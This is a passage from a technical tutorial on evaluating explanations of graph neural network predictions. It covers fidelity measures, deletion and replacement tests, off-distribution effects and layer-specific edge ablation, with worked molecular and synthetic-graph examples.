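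We also have to decide whether deletion removes atoms or only their bonds. The ether's classifier outputs "active" whenever the readout's second number is above zero. If we cut the oxygen's two bonds but leave the atom in the graph, it still contributes 1 to that number, so the prediction stays "active". If we remove the atom, the prediction becomes "inactive". Measured by changed labels, fidelity-plus is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Lu and colleagues delete the explanation's edges and then drop any node that has no edges left, which removes the oxygen here and gives a fidelity-plus of 1.

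### Two copies of the same motif

Deletion can miss a structure that the model uses if the graph contains another copy. Lu and colleagues give the example of a network that has to say whether a molecule contains at least one nitro group. Nitrobenzene has one. p-Dinitrobenzene has two, on opposite sides of its carbon ring, so deleting one of them doesn't change the correct answer.

Suppose the network starts from a score of −2, adds 4 for every nitro group, and converts the resulting score $s$ to a probability with the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-s})$.

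| Nitro groups left | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.998 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.881 |
| 0 | −2 | 0.119 |

Deleting either nitro group from p-dinitrobenzene lowers the probability by only 0.12, and the label doesn't change. Deleting both lowers it by 0.88. The network counts both groups and gives them equal weight, but someone who deleted one at a time might conclude that it uses neither.

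Comparing the scores before the logistic function shows what each group contributes, because deleting one group lowers the score by 4 and deleting both lowers it by 8. This doesn't always help, since a network whose readout takes the maximum over all atoms may give the same score for one group as for two.

In a case like this, "the model uses the group" has to mean that the group affects the output in some graphs, including ones where the other copy is missing. We can check this by finding every copy of the group and deleting the copies one at a time, then all together. The same problem arises when the network treats different structures, such as a nitro group and an aromatic amine, as signs of mutagenicity. Then we also need to delete combinations of candidate structures, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

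Here the keep test would distinguish a redundant group from an irrelevant one, because either nitro group alone gets 0.881, while an irrelevant group alone would get 0.119.

Some explanation methods can't return both nitro groups in p-dinitrobenzene without adding irrelevant atoms. SubgraphX returns one connected piece, so a piece with both groups must also contain at least four ring carbons. A fixed explanation size can also exclude relevant bonds. Without hydrogens, nitrobenzene has nine bonds, two of them nitrogen–oxygen, and p-dinitrobenzene has twelve, four of them nitrogen–oxygen. A 25% limit allows both nitrogen–oxygen bonds in the first molecule but only three of the four in the second.

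Lu and colleagues therefore let the subgraph's size vary. EiG-Search ranks the edges by importance, tries the top one, the top two and so on, and returns the set for which fidelity-plus exceeds fidelity-minus by the most. This handles separate groups well, but because the method uses those two measures to choose the set, high scores on them aren't independent evidence for the explanation.

### Explanations that are too large

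Adding more to an explanation sometimes lowers its fidelity-plus. Lu and colleagues consider a network that treats nitro groups as evidence for one class and carbon rings as evidence for the other. We can give a nitro group a score of +3 and a ring −2, so nitrobenzene scores 1, which gives the first class a probability of 0.73. Deleting the nitro group lowers the probability to 0.12, so fidelity-plus is 0.61. If the explanation also includes the ring, deleting both leaves a score of 0 and a probability of 0.50. Fidelity-plus falls to 0.23 because the ring, which also affects the prediction, is evidence against it.

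Edges that have no effect are harder to detect. Azzolin and colleagues show this with a line of nodes, $u_1 \leftarrow u_2 \leftarrow \cdots \leftarrow u_n$, and a one-layer network that classifies $u_1$. Only the message from $u_2$ can reach $u_1$ in one layer, so the correct explanation contains only the edge between them. A poor explanation might include the entire line.

To compute fidelity-plus, we delete the explanation but keep the node whose label we want to explain. Whether we delete the one edge or the whole line, $u_1$ ends up alone. Suppose the line has 100 nodes and the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.40 when $u_1$ loses its neighbour. Both explanations have a fidelity-plus of 0.50, although 98 of the 99 edges in the larger one are irrelevant. In a summing network, where node degrees don't affect the messages, both also have a perfect fidelity-minus of 0, so even together, the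 two measures don't detect the extra edges.

This happened with INSIDE-GNN's masks on BA2, which cover nearly the whole graph. They have a perfect infidelity score, and deleting them changed the prediction for every graph that the network had classified as a house.

A variant called robust fidelity-plus deletes a random selection of the explanation's edges, repeats this several times and averages the results. It has the same weakness, because each edge has a fixed chance of deletion. If that chance is 30%, the one relevant edge in the line is deleted in 30% of the runs, no matter how many irrelevant edges the explanation contains, so both explanations score 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.15.

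Azzolin and colleagues propose deleting a fixed number of edges, $b$, chosen at random from the explanation. If the explanation has $k$ edges and $r$ of them are relevant, the chance of deleting at least one relevant edge is

$$1 - \binom{k-r}{b} \bigg/ \binom{k}{b}$$

which falls as irrelevant edges are added. In the line, with $b = 1$, the chance is 1 for the correct explanation and 1/99 for the one that covers everything. The scores are 0.50 and about 0.005.

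The budget must not depend on the size of the explanation. If we always deleted a tenth of its edges, a larger explanation would lose more of them, and the chance of deleting a relevant one would stay about the same. A budget that depends on the size of the input graph is also a problem, because the chance then varies with the size of the graph. Suppose an explanation has two edges, one of them relevant, and the budget is 10% of the number of edges in the graph. In a graph with 10 edges, we delete one, and the chance of deleting the relevant edge is 1/2. In a graph with 20 edges, we delete both, so the chance is 1. Azzolin and colleagues therefore set the budget as a share of the average graph size in the dataset.

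The test used Motif2, a dataset of artificial graphs that each contain a house, a five-node cycle or a shape called a crane. The explanations came from GSAT, a self-explainable network that scores the relevance of every edge. The table shows the average necessity scores over five training runs, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Explanation with top 30% of edges | Explanation with top 90% of edges |
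|---|---|---|
| Robust fidelity-plus | 18 | 21 |
| Fixed budget | 54 | 34 |

The larger explanation scores slightly higher on the older measure but much lower with the fixed budget. However, the budget was 30% of the edges in an average graph. In a graph of that size, this removes all of the smaller explanation but only a third of the larger one, so some of the difference comes from comparing complete with partial deletion. Azzolin and colleagues also report that the score falls as explanations get larger at budgets of 3% and 5%, which would leave most of either explanation in place. This result is better evidence that the fixed-budget measure penalises irrelevant edges.

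The fixed budget can also penalise edges with small effects. If one edge has a large effect and nine have small ones, an explanation with only the first edge will get the highest necessity score. We need a sufficiency test to detect that the other nine are missing.

A small budget also fails when the graph contains redundant copies. Suppose a graph contains two houses, each with six edges, and losing any edge stops the network from detecting that house. The explanation marks all 12 edges, but one intact house is enough for the prediction. A budget of one can't damage both houses, so the label never changes and the necessity score is 0. The chance of damaging both is 36/66, or 55%, with a budget of two, and 94% with a budget of four. It therefore makes sense to try several budgets.

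### Why a perfect score requires the whole neighbourhood

Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for one class of networks, the only strictly faithful explanation of a prediction about a node is the node's whole $L$-step neighbourhood, where $L$ is the number of layers (Proposition 4). For a prediction about a whole graph, it is the entire graph. No method can therefore find a smaller subgraph that is strictly faithful for these networks.

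The key assumption is that the network is injective, meaning that different inputs always produce different outputs. Doubling a number is injective, because no two numbers have the same double. ReLU isn't, because it turns both −1 and −3 into 0. Averaging isn't either, because a node with one neighbour of value 1 gets the same average as a node with two such neighbours. The ether's network isn't injective, because it maps both of the sums (0, 1) and (1, 1) to the embedding (0, 1).

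The proposition also makes four other assumptions:

- The task has two classes.
- For node predictions, messages come only from neighbours, so there are no virtual nodes or global attention.
- The tests may delete or alter parts of the graph but may not add new ones.
- The tests measure changes in probability, not just changes in the predicted label.

Suppose an explanation leaves out an edge that carries a message to the node within $L$ layers. If we delete that edge and keep the explanation intact, the node's computation tree loses at least one entry. An injective network must give the smaller tree a different output, even if the probability only moves from 0.9000 to 0.8999, so the explanation is not strictly sufficient. The same argument applies to a node feature that the explanation leaves out.

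If the explanation includes everything that sends a message to the node, nothing outside it can affect the output, so it is strictly sufficient. Every change inside it affects the output, so it is also strictly necessary. If we add anything from further away, the explanation is no longer strictly necessary, because changes to the added part don't affect the output.

The statement needs a small correction if the neighbourhood means the full ego-graph. In a summing network, a strictly faithful explanation must leave out edges between two nodes that are both exactly $L$ steps from the centre, because no information passed along those edges reaches the centre.

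This argument does not depend on the learned weights. Two injective networks with the same number of layers have the same strictly faithful explanation for a node, even if one detects oxygen and the other counts neighbours. The explanation shows only which part of the graph the network can use, which we could have worked out from the number of layers. In the earlier example with five layers and three neighbours per node, the explanation would need all 94 nodes, however little the outermost ones influence the prediction.

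If the tests are allowed to add parts to the graph, a strictly faithful explanation might not exist. Someone could add a structure that strongly indicates the other class and reverse the prediction, whatever the explanation contains.

Azzolin and colleagues reply that we can give up strict faithfulness and look for an explanation that is faithful enough and smaller than the whole neighbourhood. This is sensible, but we then have to decide how much change in the prediction to accept. The subgraph in our first example passes if we allow the probability to move by 0.05 and fails if we allow only 0.01. A stricter limit usually requires a larger subgraph, so an explanation should come with the limit its author used.

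We can also relax the test by checking only the predicted label. In the ether, the prediction stays "active" after any deletion that keeps the oxygen, so the oxygen alone is strictly sufficient for the label. The proposition doesn't rule out this small, informative explanation, because the network isn't injective and the test ignores changes that don't affect the label.

It is unclear how far the result applies to trained networks. Azzolin and colleagues cite work that questions whether training can produce an injective classifier, and many common designs use averages or ReLU, which aren't injective. But a network doesn't have to be injective for small effects to spread across the neighbourhood.

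Wang and colleagues had already found signs of this in 2022. They made random changes to the edges around a node and compared the effect on the model's output with the effect when the model ran on the explanation subgraph. They used the squared difference between the two effects to measure unfaithfulness. On Cora, a network of citations between papers, GNNExplainer had an unfaithfulness of 0.11 when it kept every edge at its learned weight. The figure rose to 0.53 when it dropped the low-weight edges to produce an ordinary subgraph, so those edges had contributed to the explanation's faithfulness.

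On an artificial dataset with house motifs, dropping those edges made little difference (1.35 before, 1.29 after). Wang and colleagues took this as a warning about relying on artificial data. They also argued that subgraph explanations usually come with no guarantee of preserving the model's output. Their measure doesn't test this directly because it compares changes in the output, so a subgraph that always raised the output by the same amount would get a perfect score. Their experiments covered only two subgraph methods on small GCNs, so they are best read as an early sign of the problem.

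In principle, Proposition 4 need not hold for self-explainable networks. A small subgraph can be strictly faithful if the extractor selects the same subgraph however we change the rest of the graph, and if the classifier is injective and receives only that subgraph. In practice, many extractors give irrelevant edges low scores rather than zero, so some information from those edges still reaches the classifier.

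Azzolin and colleagues tried forcing the scores to be exactly 0 or 1. For a network called RAGE on BBBP, the faithfulness score rose from 33 to 46 out of 100. For GSAT on Motif2, it fell from 61 to 24, and accuracy fell from 92% to 53%. They attribute the failure to the difficulty of training with exact zeros.

### Changes that deletion can't make

A house is a five-node cycle with one extra edge across it. Deleting that edge leaves a cycle, but no deletion can turn a cycle into a house, because a house contains a triangle and deleting edges never creates one. So we should expect deletion tests on BA2 to work differently for the house and cycle classes.

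Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues reported how often deleting INSIDE-GNN's ego-graph, ten-edge and five-edge masks changed the prediction in each direction.

| Dataset | Mask | Changed in one direction | Changed in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA2 | Ego-graphs | Cycle to house: 0% | House to cycle: 100% |
| BA2 | Ten edges | Cycle to house: 0.4% | House to cycle: 100% |
| BA2 | Five edges | Cycle to house: 84% | House to cycle: 100% |
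| BBBP | Ego-graphs | Smaller class to larger: 97% | Larger class to smaller: 14% |
| Mutagen | Ego-graphs | Mutagenic to not: 54% | Not to mutagenic: 81% |

For the ego-graph masks on BA2, deletion changed every house prediction and no cycle prediction. The overall average, 49.4% of predictions changed, doesn't show this difference and could suggest that the explanations were right about half the time.

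Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues attribute the difference to the missing triangle. That can't be the whole explanation, because the five-edge masks changed 84% of cycle predictions to "house" without creating a house. The dataset seems to count each connection twice, once in each direction, so these masks may remove only two or three connections. In the ActiMine-GNN experiments, removing one node from a cycle had the same effect. In these cases, the network must be responding to something other than a complete house, such as the degrees of the remaining nodes.

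The 100% for houses is also weaker evidence than it looks, because deleting the ego-graph masks leaves very little of the graph, and the network seems to classify what is left as a cycle. Ten-edge masks from the gradient method and from GNNExplainer also changed 100% and 99% of house predictions but no cycle predictions. If the network classifies most damaged graphs as cycles, many different masks will get a perfect score for houses and close to zero for cycles, and the score will depend more on the network's default prediction than on the mask.

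The same default can affect the keep test. On BA2, five-edge masks from INSIDE-GNN, GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and the gradient method each changed 49.4% of predictions when only the mask remained. The network had classified the same share of the full graphs as houses. The simplest explanation is that it classified every small subgraph as a cycle, regardless of which edges the method had chosen.

Deleting the ego-graph masks on Mutagen changed 81% of "not mutagenic" predictions to "mutagenic", but only 54% of "mutagenic" predictions to "not mutagenic". The higher figure is surprising because, as Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues note, it is difficult to make a non-toxic molecule toxic just by removing atoms. The result describes how this network responds to incomplete molecules, and is not evidence that the deleted fragments protect against mutagenicity.

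A prediction can also depend on something that the graph lacks. The network may classify a graph as a cycle because it detects no sign of a house, which leaves no part of the graph for an explanation to mark. The same problem arose with propane, which the classifier in the ether example labels "inactive".

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues suggest developing measures that account for missing features and that add subgraphs as well as removing them. On BA2, we could do this with a single edge, adding it to a cycle to make a house or removing it from a house to make a cycle, and check whether the prediction changes accordingly. Both altered graphs would resemble the training graphs, unlike the fragments left after deleting an ego-graph mask.

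## Ruling out effects of unfamiliar graphs

A network trains on complete graphs, and nothing in its training makes its output sensible on fragments. If deleting part of a graph changes the prediction, the network may have been using that part as evidence. But the prediction may also have changed because the remaining graph is off-distribution, meaning unlike the graphs in the training data.

### How a deletion can mislead

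The nitro-group detector from the previous section started from a score of −2 and added 4 for every nitro group. Suppose a second network starts from −7 and adds 4 for every nitro group and 0.2 for every atom. If every training molecule has 25 atoms, the atoms always add 5, so both networks give the same output on all the training data, but their outputs can differ a lot on fragments with fewer atoms.

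| Graph | Atoms left | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole molecule with one nitro group | 25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Nitro group alone | 3 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| Molecule without its nitro group | 22 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Molecule without twelve other atoms | 13 | 0.88 | 0.40 |

For the second network, the keep test classifies the nitro group as not sufficient, and the delete test classifies twelve atoms unrelated to mutagenicity as necessary. Training never corrected the size term because size did not vary during training.

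The second network's formula does use the number of atoms, and in that sense the tests correctly detect it. But a chemist wants to know why the network calls one 25-atom molecule mutagenic and another harmless, and the number of atoms can't explain that.

A similar problem occurs with real molecules. In MUTAG, a dataset of compounds labelled by whether they cause mutations, the accepted explanation is a nitro group with two edges, which is far smaller than any molecule the network saw in training (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*). *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis* (Fang, Liu and colleagues) describes a network that correctly calls a molecule mutagenic because of its amino group, but also outputs "mutagenic" when given only a carbon and a chlorine atom from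 that molecule. The keep test would therefore wrongly accept the harmless chlorine as a sufficient explanation.

In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) plotted the embeddings after the readout of a network trained on MUTAG. The explanation subgraphs of toxic molecules lay closer to non-toxic molecules than to toxic ones. They take this as a sign that the subgraphs are off-distribution inputs. It could also mean that the network doesn't treat those fragments as evidence of toxicity, and the plot doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

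### Deleting a few edges at a time

One remedy is to make smaller changes, as robust fidelity-plus from the previous section does. If $E_\alpha$ picks each edge of a subgraph independently with probability $\alpha$, Zheng and colleagues define this measure and its counterpart for sufficiency as

$$\mathrm{RFid}^{+} = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(G)_y - \phi\big(G \setminus E_{\alpha_1}(R)\big)_y\right] \qquad \mathrm{RFid}^{-} = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(G)_y - \phi\big(R \cup E_{\alpha_2}(C)\big)_y\right]$$

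As before, $R$ is the explanation, $C$ is the rest of the graph and $\phi(\cdot)_y$ is the probability of class $y$, which they set to the true label. Setting $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ gives the ordinary measures. With $\alpha_1 = 0$ and $\alpha_2 = 1$, the graph never changes, which avoids the off-distribution problem but gives every explanation a score of 0. Their experiments used $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$, so each run deleted about a tenth of the edges eligible for deletion.

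The method assumes that the network agrees with an ideal classifier with probability $(1/(d+1))^{\delta}$, where $d$ is the number of edges that separate the graph from the nearest typical one. With $\delta = 0.1$, this probability is 0.93 for one edge and 0.74 for twenty. Fang and colleagues are less optimistic about small changes, because adding or deleting a single edge can violate a rule such as the limit on how many bonds an atom may have.

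Zheng and colleagues tested the measures by taking motifs that determine the correct label and damaging them, removing some edges and adding others. A good measure should rate the more damaged explanations lower. The table shows the rank correlation between fidelity-plus and the amount of damage, so the ideal is −1. Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid are artificial datasets with rings or grids attached to a tree.

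| Network and dataset | Ordinary fidelity-plus | Robust fidelity-plus |
|---|---|---|
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 |
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The improvement for GCNs is large, but on Tree-Grid with GIN, both versions ranked the explanations in exactly the wrong order, which the paper attributes to GIN's poor generalisation on that task. The near-perfect correlations are also weaker evidence than they look, because each compares only six levels of damage, with the share of added edges held fixed. The experiment therefore mostly shows that the measure is sensitive to missing motif edges. It also assumes that the network uses the motif people had defined as correct, and a network that relies on a shortcut would not.

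Deleting only a few edges can also easily give a small explanation a low score even when the prediction depends on it. A nitro group has two nitrogen–oxygen bonds, so a 10% deletion rate removes at least one of them in only 19% of runs. If losing a bond lowers the predicted probability by 0.60, robust fidelity-plus is 0.11. If a molecule has two nitro groups and either is enough for the prediction, both lose a bond in fewer than 4% of runs, so the score is close to zero. Irrelevant edges in the explanation also don't lower the score, as the example with the line of nodes in the previous section showed.

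### Replacing the rest of the graph

We can replace the part of a graph that we remove instead of leaving it out. To measure sufficiency, Azzolin and colleagues keep the explanation and replace everything else with the corresponding part of another graph from the same dataset, connected by random edges. They also delete random edges from the rest of the graph and average over eight altered graphs per explanation.

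The result is a whole graph of roughly normal size, which would solve the second network's problem with small fragments. The joins are less natural, because a random edge can give a carbon atom a fifth bond. In a GCN, the edge also changes the degrees of the nodes it connects, which changes the weights of messages inside the explanation.

The transplanted part can also contain evidence for a different class. Suppose the other graph belongs to a different class and its explanation omits the motif that determines its label. We then transplant the motif, and the new graph contains evidence for both classes. If the prediction changes, our explanation gets a poor score because of a mistake in the other graph's explanation.

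Some measures train a generative model to generate the rest of the graph. Fang and colleagues warn that such a model reproduces coincidental correlations in the data. In their example, molecules with chlorine always contain an amino group, so the generator tends to add an amino group to any fragment with chlorine. The network then outputs "mutagenic" because of the amino group, but the measure attributes this prediction to the chlorine.

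The changes chosen can affect which network appears to have the best explanations. Azzolin and colleagues compared GSAT with LECI and CIGA, two networks that also select a subgraph but are designed to generalise to new kinds of graphs. These are their sufficiency scores on Motif2, averaged over five training runs. Higher scores are better.

| Network | Replace the rest or delete edges from it | Only delete edges from it |
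|---|---|---|
| LECI | 81 ± 3 | 82 ± 3 |
| GSAT | 78 ± 1 | 84 ± 2 |
| CIGA | 65 ± 7 | 73 ± 6 |

LECI ranks first when the test allows replacement, and GSAT ranks first when it allows only deletion. The gaps between them are 3 and 2 points, about the same as the spreads, so this swap alone is weak evidence that the ranking depends on the test. On test graphs with unfamiliar base structures, CIGA and LECI swapped first and second place, with gaps smaller than the spreads. On two other datasets, the ranking was the same for both kinds of change.

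The scores themselves changed more clearly. GSAT gained 6 points on Motif2 when the test allowed only deletion, while LECI gained 1. On the unfamiliar graphs of another artificial dataset, Motif-Size, CIGA's score rose from 55 to 70, more than the spreads. Part of the reason must be that deleting a few edges changes a graph less than replacing most of it, so the comparison mixes the kind of change with its strength. Azzolin and colleagues also prove that, for some networks and graphs, two sets of permitted changes can give scores at opposite ends of the scale. They do this by choosing one set of changes that leaves the prediction the same and another that reverses it. A sufficiency score therefore means little unless its author states which changes the test made.

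### Giving less weight to unusual graphs

Fang and colleagues let the test produce some odd graphs but reduce their influence on the result. Their measure, OAR, keeps the explanation fixed and randomly adds or deletes edges elsewhere. It then averages the network's outputs on the altered graphs $G'_i$, giving each a weight $w_i$ for how typical it is, and compares the average with the original output:

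$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\phi(G'_i)_y}{\sum_i w_i} - \phi(G)_y$$

A result close to zero supports the explanation. The weights come from an autoencoder, a second network that compresses a graph into one vector per node and tries to reconstruct the edges from those vectors. It trains on the same dataset, so it should reconstruct familiar graphs well and unfamiliar ones badly. Smaller reconstruction errors give larger weights.

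Suppose the original output is 0.90 and three altered graphs get 0.88, 0.86 and 0.20, with weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The plain average is 0.65, so the explanation seems to miss a lot. The weighted average is 0.83, because the graph with the output of 0.20 is the least typical and has the lowest weight.

Training the autoencoder is slow, taking 93.7% of OAR's running time on a dataset of 70,000 images converted to graphs. SimOAR, the simplified version, drops the weights and changes only a small share of the graph's edges. Fang and colleagues justify this by observing that graphs with more changes generally got lower weights, and that graphs with the same number of changes got similar weights. They report that both versions agree with known correct explanations and with human judgement much better than earlier measures do, with SimOAR only slightly behind OAR. As with robust fidelity, this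 comparison partly tests plausibility.

The weights are reliable only if the autoencoder can distinguish typical graphs from unusual ones. Its encoder is itself a GCN, so it can't distinguish a ring of six identical nodes from two separate triangles. It gives every node in both graphs the same vector and so assigns the same probability to every possible edge. Both graphs have six nodes and six edges, so they get the same error and the same weight, even if triangles never occur in the data.

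OAR and SimOAR also change only what lies outside the explanation, so they measure sufficiency but not necessity.

### Retraining on the altered graphs

We could also make the altered graphs familiar by training on them. GInX-Eval does this in four steps:

1. Run an explanation method on every graph and rank the edges it marks by importance.
2. Remove the top share $t$ of those edges from every training and test graph.
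3. Fine-tune the original network on the altered training graphs, which means continuing its training from its current weights.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test graphs. The GInX score is $1 - \mathrm{accuracy}$, so a high score means that the removed edges were informative.

Amara and colleagues checked this on artificial graphs that contain either a house or a grid. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell even when they removed edges outside those motifs first. With fine-tuning, removing those edges did not lower accuracy, but accuracy fell sharply once they had removed the top 10% of edges ranked by the correct explanation. They conclude that the drop without fine-tuning came from unfamiliar graphs.

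That reading is reasonable, but the original network may have used something outside the motif, such as the total number of edges, and learned to use the motif when fine-tuning made the total unreliable. Accuracy would recover after fine-tuning in either case.

They then compared explanation methods on six datasets. Removing random edges did at least as much damage as removing those chosen by several established methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and PGExplainer. GNNExplainer did better and was competitive with the correct explanations. Ordinary fidelity had given roughly the reverse ranking, with gradient methods ahead of GNNExplainer. But on all but one dataset, removing random edges also did about as much damage as removing the correct explanation, so the score often can't distinguish a perfect explanation from a random one.

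The larger problem is that the retrained network may use different motifs from the original. Motifs A and B, from the section on mining, always occur together, and the original network responds only to A. If we delete A from every graph and fine-tune, the network can learn to use B instead, and its accuracy recovers. If we delete B, it keeps using A. Both motifs get the same GInX score, although only deleting A would have changed the original network's predictions. Deleting both would lower the accuracy, but we still couldn't tell which one the original used.

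Amara and colleagues acknowledge part of this when they note that correlated edges can hide each other's importance. On MUTAG, a network fine-tuned after half of all edges were randomly removed still classified 85% of molecules correctly. The remaining edges therefore contain plenty of information about the label, but the original network may have used none of it.

The gaps left by a deletion can also carry information. Removing the two oxygens from every nitro group leaves nitrogens with a single bond and no hydrogens. A fine-tuned network can learn that such a nitrogen means "mutagenic", which makes the nitro group look uninformative. The score also counts correct labels, so it doesn't measure whether the fine-tuned network agrees with the original one, including on its mistakes.

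A related approach trains one separate evaluator on graphs with randomly dropped edges, then runs the explanations through it. *RAW-Explainer* (2025) applies this to knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities. It warns that dropping edges uniformly trains the evaluator poorly, because explanation subgraphs in knowledge graphs are concentrated around particular entities. Even a well-trained evaluator would have the same limitation as fine-tuning, since its outputs describe the evaluator, not the network we want to explain.

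GInX-Eval is therefore useful for checking whether a proposed structure carries any information about the label, but we have to keep a trained network's weights fixed to learn what it uses.

### Controls for a fixed network

Most published evaluations have not dealt with the problem. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (Proszewska and Siddharth, 2026) lists the criteria used in 19 earlier papers. Sixteen measured sufficiency, but only two accounted for off-distribution graphs. The list omits OAR and GInX-Eval, so the problem has received slightly more attention than these counts suggest. Azzolin and colleagues (2026) propose another approach, a sufficiency measure that combines edge deletion, removal of everything outside the explanation, and replacement.

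No measure can remove the problem completely. If A and B always occur together in the training data, every graph with A and without B is off-distribution, so a test that uses only familiar graphs can't separate them. We have to build such a graph, but three controls help us keep the rest of it as ordinary as possible and check how much of the effect comes from the disturbance itself.

For each graph, we draw 19 random connected subgraphs with as many nodes and edges as the candidate, at the same distances from the centre of the ego-graph, and delete them one at a time. If the candidate matters no more than the other subgraphs, deleting it should cause the largest of the twenty drops in about 5% of graphs. The subgraphs should be connected because removing scattered edges damages a graph in a different way. We match distances because nodes near the centre tend to have more influence. The random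 subgraphs also shouldn't overlap the candidate, or deleting them may remove part of the same evidence.

In the example at the start of this section, deleting the nitro group lowers the second network's output from 0.88 to 0.07. Deleting any other three atoms lowers it to 0.80, so about 0.08 of the drop comes from the graph's smaller size alone.

We can make a replacement graph that keeps every node's degree by taking two edges, a–b and c–d, and reconnecting them as a–d and c–b. The degree factors in a GCN's message weights then don't change. We should first check that the network can distinguish the new graph from the original. When we reconnected two copies of the house graph this way, every embedding stayed the same, so running the network on the result could only confirm that it doesn't detect the triangle.

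In a molecule, we can replace a group with another of the same shape. For example, replacing the nitrogen in nitrobenzene's nitro group with a carbon gives benzoic acid. The new carboxyl group has the same layout as the nitro group if we leave out the hydrogens. If the prediction changes, a missing piece can't be the reason. If it doesn't change, the network may ignore the nitro group, or it may respond to both groups in the same way, so we should try several replacements.

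**Embeddings at the layer in question.** We run the training graphs through the network and store all their node embeddings at layer $\ell$. For each node in a set of held-out graphs, we measure the distance to the nearest stored embedding, and we use the 95th percentile of these distances as a cut-off. We then measure the same distance for each node in the altered graph whose embedding changed. If far more than 5% of these distances exceed the cut-off, the later layers are receiving inputs unlike those they received in training.

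The stored embeddings should come from all classes. Removing real evidence ought to move a graph towards another class, and comparing it only with the original class would make this shift look like unfamiliarity. For predictions about whole graphs, the readout needs the same check, because familiar node embeddings can still occur in an unfamiliar combination.

This example, with invented numbers, shows how the controls might work together. Suppose 100 molecules contain a candidate group, and the network gives them an average probability of 0.90 for "mutagenic". In each molecule, we delete the group, then separately delete 19 matched subgraphs. We then repeat the experiment with replacements of the same shape instead of deletions.

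| | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop for the candidate | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Average drop for the matched subgraphs | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Molecules where the candidate causes the largest drop | 14 | 81 |
| Changed embeddings beyond the cut-off | 41% | 6% |

Deleting the candidate lowers the probability by 0.60, but deleting a random piece of the same size lowers it by 0.45. The candidate causes the largest drop in only 14 molecules, compared with about 5 expected by chance, and many of the embeddings after deletion are unlike any from training. Replacing the candidate causes a smaller drop but gives much better evidence, because the embeddings stay in their usual range and the candidate's effect exceeds that of the matched subgraphs by 0.36.

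If replacing the candidate had lowered the probability by only 0.07, about as much as replacing a random piece, we would have no good reason to think that the network uses the group. Most of the original 0.60 would then come from damaging the molecule.

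## Tracing the subgraph's effect through the chosen layer

A good replacement test can show that a network uses a group of atoms somewhere between its input and its output, but not that a particular layer captures the group. An edge carries messages in every layer, so deleting it from the input graph also removes it from the later layers, and the prediction may change because of that loss.

### Cutting a bond in one layer

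We can cut one of the ether's bonds in one layer and keep it in the other. The table shows the second number of the readout, the one the classifier uses. This number is 9 for the intact molecule.

| Bond | Cut in layer 1 only | Cut in layer 2 only | Cut in both layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–C, in the ring | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| C–D, from carbon to oxygen | 5 | 7 | 4 |

Deleting A–C from the molecule lowers the number from 9 to 8. The whole effect comes from layer 2, where the bond carries information about the oxygen from C to A. Cutting the bond in layer 1 changes nothing, because there it only carries messages between two carbons. So the drop doesn't confirm that layer 1 uses the ring, even if the ring was mined from ego-graphs at that layer.

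Cutting the C–D bond in one layer lowers the number by 4, and cutting it in the other lowers it by 2. Cutting it in both lowers the number by 5 rather than 6, because one route, from the oxygen to C and back, uses the bond in both layers, so either cut alone removes it.

To test a claim about layer $\ell$, we therefore alter the subgraph in layers 1 to $\ell$ and leave the later layers alone. Let $F_{\le \ell}$ stand for the layers up to $\ell$ and $F_{> \ell}$ for everything after them. If $X$ and $E$ are the original features and edges, and $X'$ and $E'$ the altered ones, the two tests compute

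$$\text{ordinary: } F_{>\ell}\big(F_{\le \ell}(X', E'),\, E'\big) \qquad\qquad \text{limited: } F_{>\ell}\big(F_{\le \ell}(X', E'),\, E\big)$$

*On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes an ordinary network as later layers applied to the state at layer $\ell$. In a GNN, the later layers also use the edges, so we have to choose whether to give them the original graph's edges $E$ or the changed graph's edges $E'$. If we change only the elements of some atoms, for example by turning a nitro group's nitrogen into a carbon, then $E'$ equals $E$ and the two tests are the same.

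In a GCN, we also have to decide whether to recalculate node degrees after dropping a message. If we keep the original degrees, we test only that message's contribution. If we recalculate them, we also change the weights of the other messages to and from the two nodes that the dropped message connected.

### A score for every edge in every layer

Cutting each edge in each layer takes many runs. He, Mishne and their co-authors get an approximate answer from a single backward pass. They work on the layered computation graph, which has a separate copy of each node for every layer, with edges from the copies in one layer to those in the next. Each copy of an edge gets its own weight $\omega_{ij}^{(\ell)}$, which is 1 normally and 0 if we cut the edge in that layer. Its score is the derivative of the output $z$ with respect to this weight:

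$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial \omega_{ij}^{(\ell)}} = \frac{\partial z}{\partial h_j^{\ell}} \cdot \frac{\partial h_j^{\ell}}{\partial h_i^{\ell-1}} \cdot h_i^{\ell-1}$$

From right to left, the factors are the sender's embedding, the sender's effect on the receiver, and the receiver's effect on the output.

In a network without nonlinear steps such as ReLU, this score equals the drop in the output when we cut the edge in that layer, and the scores within one layer add up to the output. The second number in the ether behaves this way because ReLU never changes it. In layer 1, the oxygen's message to C contributes 4, its message to E contributes 2, and the part that stays on the oxygen contributes 3, for a total of 9. Cutting both of the oxygen's bonds in layer 1 lowers the number by 6.

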